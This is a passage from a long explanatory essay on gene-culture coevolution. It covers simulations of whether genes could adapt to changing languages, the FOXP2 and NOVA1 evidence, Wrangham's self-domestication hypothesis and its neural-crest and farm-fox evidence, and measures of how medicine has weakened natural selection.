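A change in *TKTL1* may have affected how brains grow, but it has no obvious connection with any particular custom. Language is a better test of how closely genes can follow culture. People learn it from one another, yet children pick it up so easily that many linguists think part of its grammar is innate. Noam Chomsky called this part universal grammar and thought every human language obeys its principles. One proposed principle governs what pronouns can refer to. In "John sees himself", "himself" has to mean John, while in "John sees him", "him" can't. A different rule would apparently serve speakers just as well, so linguists who accept universal grammar call such principles arbitrary.

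Pinker and Bloom (1990) argued that natural selection could have favoured any genes that encode arbitrary principles of language, because conventions are useful as long as everyone shares them. Two modems, for example, can exchange data under many different settings, provided both use the same ones. Once a group had settled on a convention, children whose genes helped them learn it would have had an advantage.

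Christiansen and Chater (2008), in *Language as shaped by the brain*, argued that genes could not have adapted to the conventions of language, because languages change much faster than gene frequencies. They call language a "moving target", since a convention that disappears within a few centuries doesn't last long enough for selection to adapt genes to it. They propose that languages adapted to brains instead, as forms that people find hard to learn, say or understand drop out of use and easier ones survive. English speakers, for example, tend to put long phrases after short ones, while Japanese speakers do the reverse. In each language the preferred order reduces the load on memory, so neither habit needs a gene of its own.

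Christiansen and Chater also point out that languages diverged as people spread across the world. If genes had adapted to local languages, they should have diverged too, and children should find their ancestors' language easier to learn than a foreign one. There is no sign of this. *The Biological Origin of Linguistic Diversity* (Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues, 2012) notes that Aboriginal Australians, whose ancestors separated from those of Europeans at least 40,000 years ago, readily learn English. Because useful alleles could have spread in that time, this is strong evidence that genes did not adapt to particular languages after people dispersed. It is much weaker evidence about the period before, when the ancestors of everyone alive still lived in Africa.

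### How a learned trait becomes innate

Pinker and Bloom's proposal depends on the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described in 1896. Through this effect, a trait that individuals once had to acquire can become innate. Walking barefoot, for example, hardens the soles of the feet. Suppose that at first this takes months of wear, but some people's skin hardens faster because of their genes. They get fewer infected cuts and leave more children, so after many generations most people's soles harden after a little walking. Eventually a child's soles may thicken before it has walked at all. This happens because selection favours people who need less wear to develop hard soles, not because parents pass on their own hardened skin. Biologists call the outcome genetic assimilation.

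It works for feet because the ground stays hard. The moving-target argument is that grammar does not stay put in the same way.

### Simulated learners

Chater, Reali and Christiansen (2009) used simulated learners in *Restrictions on biological adaptation in language evolution* to test the argument that language changed too fast for genes to follow. Smith (2018) describes the set-up in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*. A feature of the language can take one of two values, L+ or L−. Each learner inherits a gene that favours L+, favours L− or is neutral, and guesses until it finds the value the population uses. Faster learners have more offspring.

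If a gene biases a learner to guess one value with probability *p*, the learner needs 1/*p* guesses on average when the language has that value and 1/(1 − *p*) when it has the other.

| Gene | Guesses if the language matches | Guesses if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 2 |
| Biased, *p* = 0.8 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Biased, *p* = 0.95 | 1.05 | 20 |

If the language matches the gene in a share *m* of generations, a biased learner averages

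*m*/*p* + (1 − *m*)/(1 − *p*)

guesses. This equals 2, the neutral learner's figure, exactly when *m* = *p*. A gene with a 95% bias therefore beats a neutral one only if the language has the favoured value more than 95% of the time. (The rule is approximate, because in the simulation selection acts afresh in each generation and does not average over many.)

With a fixed language, the matching gene took over. When the language switched between values, even at modest rates, the neutral gene spread instead. An earlier conference paper, *The Baldwin Effect Works for Functional, but Not Arbitrary, Features of Language*, by Christiansen, Reali and Chater, gives the speeds for a larger version, in which 100 learners had to acquire 20 features, each with its own gene. Half of the genes were neutral at the start, the fastest half of the learners reproduced, and each gene had a 1% chance of mutating.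 With a fixed language, over 95% of the genes that had started out biased or neutral matched the language among the top learners after 51 generations. Under other settings this took between 23 and 1,045 generations, but it always happened. When each feature changed at random at a rate of 10% per generation, ten times the mutation rate, the genes no longer came to match the language.

They then let genes influence the language, as would happen if people's biases affect how they speak. Genetic assimilation returned only when the learners' genes determined at least half of the direction of change, and it then took 835 generations, or about 22,000 years. Chater and colleagues had a similar result in 2009. When genetic influence was strong enough for assimilation, the language quickly came to match the learners' existing biases, whether or not selection was acting on the genes. Their paper, *Restrictions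 on biological adaptation in language evolution*, concludes that the genetic basis of language mostly predates language.

Baronchelli and colleagues extended the model to populations that split in two. When language changed slowly, each population's genes adapted to its own language and the two diverged genetically. When it changed fast, neutral genes came to dominate in both. Only the second outcome matches the present, in which languages are diverse and children can learn any of them. Contact between the groups also favoured neutral genes, because learners sometimes had to acquire the other group's language.

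In their most important test, Baronchelli and colleagues considered whether genes could have adapted to early language, which may have changed as little as stone tools did for hundreds of thousands of years. They started with a fixed language and steadily raised the rate of change to 10% over 2,000 generations. The genes adapted at first, but neutral versions replaced the biased ones as change sped up. This result depends on neutral versions remaining available, which a mutation rate of 1% ensures. In a real population, an adaptation that involved many genes might be much harder to undo.

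### How realistic the rates are

A 10% rate of change per generation is very fast. If a change means switching to the other value, a feature has only a 55% chance of having its original value after ten generations, or about 270 years, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Real grammars are more stable than that, and English readers can still follow a novel from the 1750s.

But gene frequencies in the simulation also change unrealistically fast, because half of each generation leaves no offspring. A grammatical convention that lasted 2,000 years would end before an allele with a 2% advantage had risen from 1% to 5%. The whole Indo-European family, which includes English, Russian and Hindi, diverged from a common source in less than 10,000 years. Slower, more realistic language change therefore does not make it plausible that selection made ordinary conventions innate.

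The size of the penalties is a more serious problem. In the table, a gene with an 80% bias saves 0.75 guesses when it is right and adds 3 when it is wrong. De Boer and Thompson (2018), in *Biology-Culture Co-evolution in Finite Populations*, found that fast cultural change does make genetic adaptation less likely, but that the effect shrinks in larger populations and where genes have more influence on culture. According to Smith, they also removed the extra penalty for a wrong bias. Moderate rates of language change then made little difference to whether biased genes took over, across a wide range of settings. When gains and losses are equal, a biased gene is favored if the language matches it slightly more than half the time, and speakers who share the bias can help keep the language matching it. Nobody has measured how much a mismatched bias would slow a real child, so we can't tell which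 version is closer to the truth.

Other critics doubt that genes change too slowly to follow language. *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* (2018) summarises replies by Számadó and colleagues, who argue that populations with plenty of genetic variation can adapt quickly and that selection can also produce systems for coping with change, such as the immune system. They also cite the disputed claim that human evolution recently sped up a hundredfold, but this would not make any single allele spread faster. The comparison with the immune system is a better argument, but it supports Baronchelli and colleagues, who think that humans evolved a flexible way of learning whatever language surrounds them.

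### Why weak biases may be enough

Thompson, Kirby and Smith (2016) give a different reason why strong innate rules might not evolve, one that would hold even if languages changed slowly. In their model, which Smith reviews, learners combine what they hear with an inborn expectation. A learner has 100 genes that bear on one feature, and if 51 of them favour L+, it starts out 51% sure that the language is L+. It then updates by Bayes' rule:

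odds of L+ after listening = odds of L+ before × (probability of the speech under L+ / probability under L−).

The learner adopts whichever value is more probable. Those who share their language with more of the population have more offspring.

Suppose one learner starts out giving L+ a 51% probability and another gives it 99%, and the speech they hear fits L+ and its alternative equally well. Both adopt L+, because any probability over 50% is enough. A slight shared preference can therefore lead a whole population to adopt L+. Smith calls this unmasking, because culture exposes a tiny genetic difference to selection. Once nearly everyone speaks L+, children hear plenty of evidence for it and learn it whatever their exact bias. The difference between 51% and 99% then has almost no effect on reproduction, which Smith calls masking.

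*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* reports the model's results from two opposite starting points. In one, learners could acquire only one type of language, and in the other they had no preference among types. Both populations ended up with a very weak bias and a nearly universal language. A universal pattern is therefore poor evidence for a strong innate rule.

The result depends on learners always choosing the more probable value. If they chose each value in proportion to its probability, then when the evidence was ambiguous the first learner would pick L+ 51% of the time and the second 99% of the time, so the stronger bias would keep its advantage. How closely children's learning resembles either rule is an empirical question.

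### Features that stay the same

Christiansen and Chater's argument is about arbitrary conventions, and they allow that selection could favour genes for features useful in any language. The conference paper also tests this. Its learners met in random pairs, scored points for successful communication, and reproduced if they were in the top half. Biased genes took over within 33 to 269 generations, even when every gene started neutral. In *Biological Adaptations for Functional Features of Language*, Christiansen, Reali and Chater (2011) likewise concluded that cultural change need not stop such features from becoming innate.

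This conclusion follows partly from an assumption in the simulation. Random change affects one learner at a time, so it never moves the whole population's language to a new value, whereas in the simulation of arbitrary features it does. But the assumption is reasonable if a feature helps people communicate no matter which language they speak.

Genes probably could have adapted to word learning, because every language requires children to learn thousands of words, even though the words keep changing. Vocal learning, the ability to copy new sounds, and the ability to handle sequences are other candidates for this kind of adaptation. Smith describes dogs that can tell "take the bone to the ball" from "take the ball to the bone", which suggests that our ancestors already had some ability to handle sequences that selection could extend. *Evolution of speech-specific cognitive adaptations* notes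 that vocal mimicry has evolved relatively quickly in other groups of animals.

A simulation of vowels by Bart de Boer, which Smith also reviews, shows how the loop could work. Speakers adjust their vowels so that others can tell them apart, which pushes the vowels to the edges of the range that people can pronounce and hear. People with a slightly wider range then communicate better and have more children. As the range widens, the vowels spread to fill it, and a still wider range becomes an advantage again. Particular vowels may change within a few lifetimes, but people still need to tell them apart, just as people in Missouri kept boiling food while the thickness of their cooking pots changed.

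### FOXP2 and the sweep that disappeared

The genetic evidence does little to show which of these abilities selection favoured. Researchers identified *FOXP2*, the first gene linked to speech, through the KE family, some of whose members have a mutation in it that causes severe trouble with speech and language. *FOXP2*, a review of the gene, reports that the human protein differs from the chimpanzee's at two positions. One of the two changes also arose independently in some carnivores and bats, so it can't explain speech on its own.

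In 2002 Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported a selective sweep at *FOXP2* within the past 200,000 years, which led to speculation that the gene had made modern language possible. They had sequenced three introns, which are noncoding parts of the gene, in only 20 people. The later discovery that Neanderthals had the same protein cast doubt on that date, because their ancestors had separated from ours much earlier.

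Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018), in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, traced the original result to the mixture of people in the sample. Enard's test used Tajima's *D*, which compares the average number of differences between pairs of DNA sequences with the number of sites that vary in the whole sample. After a sweep, most variants are new and rare, so many sites vary but any two people differ at few of them, and *D* is strongly negative. A sample of mostly non-Africans with a few Africans produces the same pattern without a sweep. Non-Africans descend from a small founding group, so they are genetically similar. Adding a few Africans, whose DNA is more diverse, adds many variable sites but barely raises the average difference.

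The table gives *D* for 53 genomes from around the world.

| People in the sample | Average for similar stretches of the genome | *FOXP2* | Among the lowest 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.760 | −1.305 | Yes |
| Africans | −0.425 | −0.573 | No |
| Non-Africans | −0.164 | −0.657 | No |

In a second, larger dataset, the three introns from the 2002 study still stood out, as their *D* was among the lowest 5% for non-Africans. However, Atkinson and colleagues found that *D* varies widely between neighbouring parts of the gene, so a signal that depends on choosing those three stretches is weak. A test for selection more than 200,000 years ago was inconclusive (P = 0.68).

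Data from the Khomani San of southern Africa also weakened the case for a later candidate, a variant in another intron that Neanderthals lacked and that nearly all living people seemed to have. Among the Khomani San, 43% of copies of the gene carry the older version. If the newer version had swept through the ancestors of everyone alive, the older one should have disappeared. The San also speak languages as complex as anyone else's, so the newer version can't be essential for speech.

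Damaging *FOXP2* disrupts speech, but ordinary variation in the gene does not seem to matter much. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* tested 13 common variants in 812 people and found no link with language ability.

*The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* examined ten genes associated with language impairment and dyslexia, and reported several selective sweeps after the split from Neanderthals. Sweeps near such genes don't show that selection favoured language, because the genes may have other effects. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* illustrates the point by noting that parts of the brain are active in chess players, but nobody concludes that they evolved for chess.

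### What mice with a human gene can show

A newer candidate is *NOVA1*, whose protein helps nerve cells splice RNA, cutting and rejoining the copies made from genes. Almost all living people have a version that differs by one amino acid from the one in Neanderthals and Denisovans. In 2025, *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* reported that mice given the human version made different calls. The protein bound to RNA as before, and genes in the brain were active at nearly the same levels, but splicing changed in several RNAs associated with vocalisation. Some of the differences in their calls, including a lower peak pitch in simple syllables, resembled those in mice with the human changes to *FOXP2*.

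The experiment shows that this one change can affect a mammal's brain and voice, which a statistical sign of selection cannot show, but it does not show that the change helped people talk. Mice learn little or nothing of their calls from other mice, so a difference in pitch is weak evidence about learning words. The resemblance to *FOXP2* mice may mean that both genes affect the same circuits, but it does not show which circuits, or whether the new calls affect how mice communicate. The experiment also does not date the change or show that selection spread it. As with *TKTL1*, studying any living people who carry the old version would be more direct.

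### Which parts of language the speed argument covers

The argument that language changed too fast for genes to follow is strongest for conventions that differ between languages, such as vocabulary, word order and case endings. Genes still influence languages, however. If Christiansen and Chater are right, the brains that selection produced have determined which conventions people can easily learn and keep using.

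The argument that language changed too fast for genes to follow doesn't apply to abilities that every language requires, such as learning words and copying sounds. People could have needed these abilities for as long as they have spoken, so selection for them remains plausible, although neither *FOXP2* nor *NOVA1* is yet good evidence of it.

Arbitrary universals, such as the supposed rule about pronouns, are the hardest case. If a rule really holds in every language, something must have kept it stable, so the speed of language change alone can't explain why genes failed to encode it. If a general limit on memory or thought kept it stable, no special gene is necessary. If a genetic bias did, the bias must have existed before the rule became universal, but Thompson, Kirby and Smith's model suggests that it could have been very weak.

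## Whether humans domesticated themselves

The anthropologist Richard Wrangham thinks that once people could talk well enough to plot, the weaker men in a group could agree to kill a bully, and that many generations of such killings made the species calmer. He and Brian Hare, another anthropologist, call this self-domestication, because domestic animals are also calmer than their wild relatives. It is the clearest proposal that a social practice changed what people want to do, whereas drinking milk and exposure to malaria changed what they could digest or survive.

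According to *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Franz Boas was the first to call humans "self-domesticated", but neither he nor his successors offered a mechanism, and critics often dismissed the idea of self-domestication as untestable. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes a passage in which Darwin suggests that executing and imprisoning criminals removes some bad dispositions from the population. Wrangham's version adds an explanation of who did the killing and why it started.

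### Reactive and planned aggression

Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, separates two kinds of violence. A man who punches someone over an insult shows reactive aggression, which is impulsive. A man who waits with two friends beside the path his enemy takes each morning shows proactive aggression, which is planned. The two depend on different brain mechanisms, so selection could weaken one without weakening the other. According to the hypothesis, selection weakened only reactive aggression, which is compatible with a species that is peaceful at home and still goes to war.

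Wrangham reports that aggressive conflict within groups is 100 to 1,000 times rarer among people than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos, but that deaths from fighting between groups are about as common among mobile hunter-gatherers as among chimpanzees. These figures fit the self-domestication hypothesis, but they don't show that genes account for the difference. People may restrain themselves, whatever their inborn temper, because they expect their neighbours to punish them. A comparison with living apes also can't show when the difference arose.

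### From alpha males to executions

Wrangham assumes that our ancestors more than 300,000 years ago lived much as chimpanzees do, with one male rising to the top by beating the others in single combat and fathering more children than they did. Chimpanzees can kill together, but they can't name a victim in advance, find out whether others agree, or arrange a place to meet. People with sophisticated language can do all of this and choose a moment when the victim can't fight back, so the killers run little risk. Men who lash out at every challenger therefore leave fewer children.

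Some evidence from living peoples supports this. Anthropologists have recorded capital punishment among mobile hunter-gatherers on every inhabited continent where they lived, and aggressive bullies are common victims. Groups usually try ridicule, reprimands and ostracism first. Joseph Henrich similarly proposes that communities punished people who broke social norms with growing severity, up to death, and that this favoured people inclined to learn and follow rules.

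Wrangham compares this explanation with eight others and rejects most of them because they leave the bully in power. If women preferred gentle men, a violent man could still force himself on them, as male chimpanzees and baboons do. If hunters refused to work with him, he could take their food, as a male lion takes what the females kill. Weapons would have made killing him easier, but they can't explain why only *Homo sapiens* changed, since people had throwing spears by 400,000 years ago and Neanderthals had weapons too. Some researchers still prefer other causes. *Swearing as a catalyst of technological development* (2026) lists changes in foraging, a worsening climate, the settling of new territories and shared childcare, but not punishment.

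Wrangham concedes that nobody can measure how often people carried out executions in the distant past, but by a rough calculation, rare executions would be enough for the hypothesis, given 300,000 years. If a group kills the most hot-tempered 1% of its men in every generation before they have children, the surviving men are on average 0.027 standard deviations calmer. Women's tempers are unaffected, so the parents as a whole are about 0.013 calmer, and if 30% of the variation in temper is heritable, their children are about 0.004 calmer. At that rate the average falls by a full standard deviation in roughly 250 generations, or 6,700 years.

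But this holds only if a hot temper brings no other advantage. If men one standard deviation above average in temper have 3% more children, that almost exactly cancels the effect of the executions. An alpha male's advantage in a chimpanzee-like group would be much larger than 3%. So the executions must either have been common or have deterred bullying so completely that it brought no rewards. Where fear alone was enough to deter bullies, selection would have favoured the ability to judge when to hold back, which is different from a calmer temper.

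### How much of this is culture

Killing a tyrant by agreement is a cultural practice if people learn from their elders that it is right and how to do it. If any group of apes that could talk would come up with it independently, it owes more to language than to tradition. Henrich's account depends on learned norms, while Wrangham's depends mainly on language. Wrangham doubts that norms spreading between groups mattered so early, because he knows of no documented case in which that kind of cultural selection changed genes.

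The early date makes it harder to argue that culture caused self-domestication. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 315,000 years old, already have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brow ridges than earlier humans. Wrangham quotes Peter Richerson and colleagues, who warn that culture is less likely to have caused selection for docility if that selection began before there is evidence of sophisticated culture than if it began in the past 150,000 years. The culture of 300,000 years ago did include a new way of preparing stone cores, the first known use of ochre, and the carrying of stone over longer distances, but this evidence doesn't show whether people had shared rules about violence.

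The fourth step of the loop would be calmer people learning more from one another. Cieri, Churchill and colleagues argue for this step in *Craniofacial Feminization, Social Tolerance, and the Origins of Behavioral Modernity* (2014). They propose that tolerance of strangers let people live at higher densities and exchange techniques, and that this made possible the innovation and symbolic thought of the past 200,000 years.

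### The domestication syndrome and the neural crest

Fossils don't preserve temperament, so the case for early selection depends on a link between temperament and skeletal traits. Darwin noticed that domestic mammals share a set of traits that their wild relatives lack. Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014), in *The “Domestication Syndrome” in Mammals*, list tameness, white patches, floppy ears, shorter muzzles, smaller teeth, smaller brains, more frequent breeding and longer-lasting juvenile behaviour. They propose a single developmental cause for all of these traits.

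Neural crest cells form in the early embryo, along the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord, and then migrate through the body. They become pigment cells, much of the skull and face, the cells that form teeth, and the inner part of the adrenal glands, which release stress hormones. Farmers who breed from the tamest animals favour those with weaker stress responses. Wilkins and colleagues propose that these animals tend to have slightly too few neural crest cells in the right places, because of small differences in dozens of genes, and that the same shortage leaves patches of skin without pigment and makes the jaws and teeth smaller.

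For humans, the account predicts that selection for a calmer temper also made faces and teeth smaller, through the same genes. Most of the fossil argument depends on this prediction, because a shrinking face is evidence of a milder temper only if the same genes affect both.

Humans only partly match domestic animals. Wrangham relies on four traits that archaeologists use to recognise domestic animals: a smaller body, a shorter face with smaller teeth, less difference between the sexes, and a smaller brain. But human brains were large throughout the period when people were supposedly becoming tame, and the claim that they shrank later is disputed.

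### Smaller faces

Cieri and colleagues compared 13 skulls older than 80,000 years, 41 from between 38,000 and 10,000 years ago, and 1,367 from twentieth-century people, according to their university's announcement, *Society bloomed with gentler personalities and more feminine faces* (2014). Brow ridges became smaller and upper faces shorter. According to The Conversation's *Early humans had to become more feminine*, high testosterone goes with long faces and heavy brows, so the researchers interpret the change as a sign that testosterone fell, and men with less of it are less prone to sudden violence.

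The trend is probably real, though 13 skulls are few for such a long period. The inference from faces to hormones is much weaker, because faces can shrink for other reasons. People who cut and cook their food chew less, so their jaws grow smaller. Bodies also became lighter, and chance can change skull shape in a small population. Comparisons with Neanderthals can also mislead, because Neanderthal faces changed as well after the two lineages separated. Wrangham adds that living men with narrower faces tend to be less reactively aggressive. But he also reports that other people see such men as less aggressive, and how people treat a man could affect his behavior.

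Bonobos are the best comparison among wild animals. Wrangham thinks that they, too, became tamer than a chimpanzee-like ancestor, because females formed coalitions against violent males. The Leakey Foundation reports that under stress bonobos produce more cortisol but, unlike chimpanzees, no extra testosterone, and quotes Hare as saying it is very hard to find a brow ridge in a bonobo. These observations support a link between temperament and facial features, though one pair of species can't establish it. They also weaken the case that culture tamed humans, because if bonobos became calmer without language, norms or executions, humans might have as well.

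Dogs are a less useful comparison than they seem. *Craniofacial Feminization in Canine and Human Evolution*, a CARTA talk by one of Cieri's co-authors, describes parallel changes in the face from wolf to dog and from archaic to modern humans. But *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the difference in muzzle length between dogs and their wild relatives disappears when researchers include a wide range of breeds.

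### BAZ1B and the human face

The most direct test of the neural crest account in humans is *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region* (Zanella, Vitriolo and colleagues, 2019), a study of the gene *BAZ1B*. People with Williams syndrome have one copy, instead of two, of *BAZ1B* and 27 neighbouring genes, and they tend to have small lower faces and be unusually friendly. People with an extra copy of these genes show roughly the opposite traits.

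The team grew neural crest cells from four people with the deletion, three with the duplication and four with neither, and reduced *BAZ1B* activity by about 40% or 70%. The activity of 448 other genes rose or fell with it. The team then compared these genes with a list of places in the genome where nearly all living people differ from Neanderthals and Denisovans. The clearest overlap was with genes that had many such differences in the DNA that controls them. Zanella and colleagues call this the "first empirical validation of the human self-domestication hypothesis".

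That overstates the result. Neural crest cells build the face, and human faces differ from Neanderthal ones, so genes active in those cells should show such changes regardless of why faces shrank. Reducing *BAZ1B* also didn't consistently slow migration. When the team timed how fast cells filled a gap in the dish, the reduction slowed cells from people with the duplication but sped up cells from people with the deletion. Nobody knows whether the modern changes raised or lowered the gene's activity by enough to matter.

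The link to behaviour is weaker still. Good evidence connects *BAZ1B* with faces. One patient whose deletion spared the gene had much milder signs of Williams syndrome, and *A genome-wide screen for modifiers of transgene variegation* reports that mice with a damaged copy have skulls like those of people with the syndrome. But researchers have linked extreme friendliness in dogs to a neighbouring gene, *GTF2I*. If *BAZ1B* shapes the face and *GTF2I* affects sociability, the two traits occur together in Williams syndrome only because one deletion removes both genes, and evolution could have changed either without the other.

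### The farm foxes

The idea that tameness brings the other traits with it comes mostly from an experiment that Dmitry Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959. He started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes and bred only the least fearful. The usual story is that within ten generations wild foxes became affectionate animals with floppy ears, curled tails and white patches.

Lord and colleagues showed that the foxes descended from fur-farm animals in eastern Canada and were not wild. Breeders there had kept foxes since the late nineteenth century and had deliberately selected for white markings. Photographs from the 1920s show farmers there holding tame foxes. The table gives the frequencies that Lord and colleagues collected for the Siberian animals.

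| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected foxes | Present on the Canadian farms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

White patches and curled tails became more common among the tame foxes, but such differences can arise by chance in a line bred from a few founders. The neural crest account also predicts that, within the tame line, the tamest foxes are the most likely to have white patches. Lord and colleagues found no data showing such a link between tameness and any of the traits. They also found no species in which the traits appeared when selection for tameness began, became more common because of it, and occurred together with tameness in individuals.

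Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev, disputes this reading. She accepts that some of the farm foxes were calm, but puts them at under 10%, according to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*. Melinda Zeder points out that signs of the syndrome in farm foxes can't be evidence that the syndrome doesn't exist. Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, call the criteria too strict because they exclude changes found in nearly all domestic animals, such as smaller brains. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, answer that many of the brain comparisons use the wrong wild animal. For example, researchers compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic ones.

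Some traits do seem to recur in domestic animals, as Trut and Zeder argue. But the hypothesis that humans domesticated themselves also depends on tameness causing the other traits, and the fox experiment no longer shows that.

### Other reasons for shared traits

Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, accept that the traits recur and explain them without shared genes. Captivity stops males from fighting over mates and limits females' choice of partner. It also changes the food supply and the danger from predators, and puts mothers under stress. Horns, large teeth, heavy skulls and bright colours all help males to fight or attract mates, and all develop from neural crest cells. These traits diminish when males no longer need them.

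Helen King and Henry Donaldson kept wild-caught rats for 25 generations without trying to tame them. Only six of the first 20 wild females bred. Later generations lost their fear of people, bred reliably and included piebald and white animals. The study has been cited as evidence that domestic traits can appear without selection for tameness, but the rats that bred in cages were probably the calmer ones, so selection for tameness may have happened anyway. The aggressive line of the Siberian foxes is better evidence, because the experimenters bred it for the opposite of tameness and it has domestic traits too.

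Applied to humans, this account keeps much of Wrangham's story but removes its best evidence. If coalitions stopped the strongest fighters from dominating, heavy brows and large faces would have lost their use and shrunk. The fossils would then show that fighting no longer gave men an advantage, but not that men had become less inclined to fight. Wrangham replies that no other kind of selection is known to produce the whole syndrome, and that people resemble domestic animals in physiology and behaviour as well as in their bones. He also concedes that the human traits may be a series of unrelated adaptations, and that reduced aggression may date from much earlier in the genus *Homo*.

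### What would settle it

According to Gleeson and Wilson, Wilkins and his co-authors have named findings that would refute the neural crest account. The most useful would be that domestic embryos have as many neural crest cells as the embryos of their wild relatives. Another would be a complete lack of mutations in neural crest genes among domestic animals, but this is a poor test because a search through enough genes will nearly always find some mutations.

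The best available test in humans would compare living siblings who inherited different versions of the DNA near *BAZ1B* and its targets. Many of the changes there are in more than 90% of copies but not all, so some people still carry the older versions. Comparing siblings would rule out differences in family and ancestry. If the older versions went with both heavier faces and quicker tempers, that would be strong evidence for a shared cause. If they affected only faces, the fossil record of faces would no longer be evidence about temper. Each variant probably has a small effect, so the study would need a very large number of siblings.

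Wrangham's explanation of why only *Homo sapiens* changed also predicts that our ancestors could talk much better than Neanderthals could. If good evidence showed that Neanderthals were our equals in language, his explanation for the difference would fail, though selection against violent men could still have happened for another reason.

Ancient DNA can't yet test the hypothesis directly. The 2026 study of western Eurasia found only a weak signal for behavioural traits, and it covers the last 18,000 years, long after most of the proposed change. Genomes of *Homo sapiens* from 300,000 to 100,000 years ago would cover the right period, but none have been recovered, partly because DNA survives poorly in warm African soils. Even with such genomes, geneticists would need to find alleles that reliably affect reactive aggression in living people, and rule out family background and ancestry as explanations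 for the association.

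## Whether medicine and technology have weakened selection

Medicine keeps alive people who would once have died young, so it is the most obvious way culture might have shielded people from selection. Its effect is the reverse of the executions in Wrangham's hypothesis, which would have changed the species by killing some men before they had children. In rich countries, fewer than one child in a hundred now dies before adulthood, so selection through early death has nearly stopped there. But selection also acts through differences in how many children adults have, and medicine has not evened those out.

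### How much selection is possible

In 1958 the geneticist James Crow proposed a way to calculate the most that selection could do in a population, using only its births and deaths. His index, now called the opportunity for selection, is

*I* = *V* / *m*²,

where *m* is the average number of children per person born and *V* is the variance of that number. The average includes people who died in infancy and so had none. The index splits into two parts:

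*I* = (1 − *p*)/*p* + *F*/*p*.

Here *p* is the share of people who survive to reproductive age, and *F* is the same ratio of variance to squared mean, calculated only for survivors. The first term comes from differences in mortality and the second from differences in fertility.

The table shows what happens when child mortality falls from 40% to 1%, first with family sizes unchanged and then with smaller families.

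| Child mortality | Children per surviving adult | Mortality part | Fertility part | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | mean 4, variance 8 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| 1% | mean 4, variance 8 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 1% | mean 2, variance 3 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Better survival removes almost all of the mortality part of the index of opportunity for selection, and about two-thirds of the total. Smaller families then raise the index again, because a difference of one child matters more when the average is two than when it is four.

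The index gives only an upper limit on selection, because selection changes genes only if the differences in reproduction are partly heritable, and many of them come from luck, such as losing a husband at sea. Birth control also makes the fertility part harder to interpret, so *Cancer incidence increasing globally*, a paper on relaxed selection, recommends using the mortality part alone. By that measure, selection has almost vanished in rich countries, but the measure leaves out differences in fertility, through which selection could still act there.

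Courtiol, Pettay and colleagues (2012), in *Natural and sexual selection in a monogamous historical human population*, calculated the index from church registers that recorded everyone in four Finnish parishes from birth to death. The sample was 5,923 people born between 1760 and 1849. Only 54% of the boys and 57% of the girls reached 15, and about 60% of the whole sample had no children. The index was 2.27, and deaths before 15 accounted for 35% of it. Among those who reached 15 it was 0.82, so preventing every child's death would have cut the index by nearly two-thirds, much as in the table.

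Courtiol and colleagues compare this figure with 0.65 for Utah in the early 1890s, where over 80% of children survived to 16, and 0.55 for the present-day United States. The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain because studies differ in whom they count. When the team left out everyone without children, as some earlier researchers had done, the Finnish figure for men fell from 2.52 to 0.31.

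When the index falls, the maximum speed of evolution also falls, but by a smaller proportion. The most that selection can change any trait's average in one generation is √*I* standard deviations, which is 1.51 for the Finnish parishes and 0.74 for the modern United States. This limit only halved, although the index fell by three-quarters. Wealth did not shield the Finns from selection, since the index was almost the same for landowners' children as for those of landless families.

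### Selection through births

Before contraception, a woman who had her first child early usually had a larger family. In *Evidence for evolution in response to natural selection in a contemporary human population*, Milot, Mayer and colleagues (2011) studied this on Île aux Coudres, an island in the St Lawrence River in Quebec. Thirty families settled there in the eighteenth century, and their descendants mostly married one another, which gave the researchers a family tree covering many generations. Among women who married between 1800 and 1939, the average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22.

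The team compared relatives of every degree to estimate how much of the fall was genetic. A woman's breeding value is the part of her age at first birth that comes from genes she can pass on, and the team estimated it from her own age at first birth and those of her relatives. Breeding values fell by 2.95 years over the period in one dataset and by 1.74 years in another, which left out families with unusually long gaps between births. That is roughly a third to a half of a year per generation. In simulations of pure drift, a trend as strong as the first appeared 0.9% of the time, and one as strong as the second appeared 5.8% of the time.

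Better food could also have made women mature earlier, but Milot and colleagues argue that it should then have improved child survival, which did not happen. Habits passed down in families are a more serious alternative explanation, because a daughter can learn from her mother to marry young, but the team found that sisters resembled each other no more than their genes predicted. The estimated genetic change is still unusually large, at 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations of the trait in five generations, and it depends on a heritability of 30% to 55%, when the average in other populations is 11%. The island probably shows that selection can act within a few generations, but it is a poor guide to how fast selection usually acts.

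Sanjak, Sidorenko and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence of directional and stabilizing selection in contemporary humans*, compared the traits of 217,728 women and 158,638 men in the UK Biobank with how many children they had. Women one standard deviation above average in schooling had 6% fewer children, and men about 1% fewer. Taller women had slightly fewer children and taller men slightly more. Among men, however, the researchers found no genetic correlation between height and number of children, so selection on men's height would not be expected to change height in the next generation.

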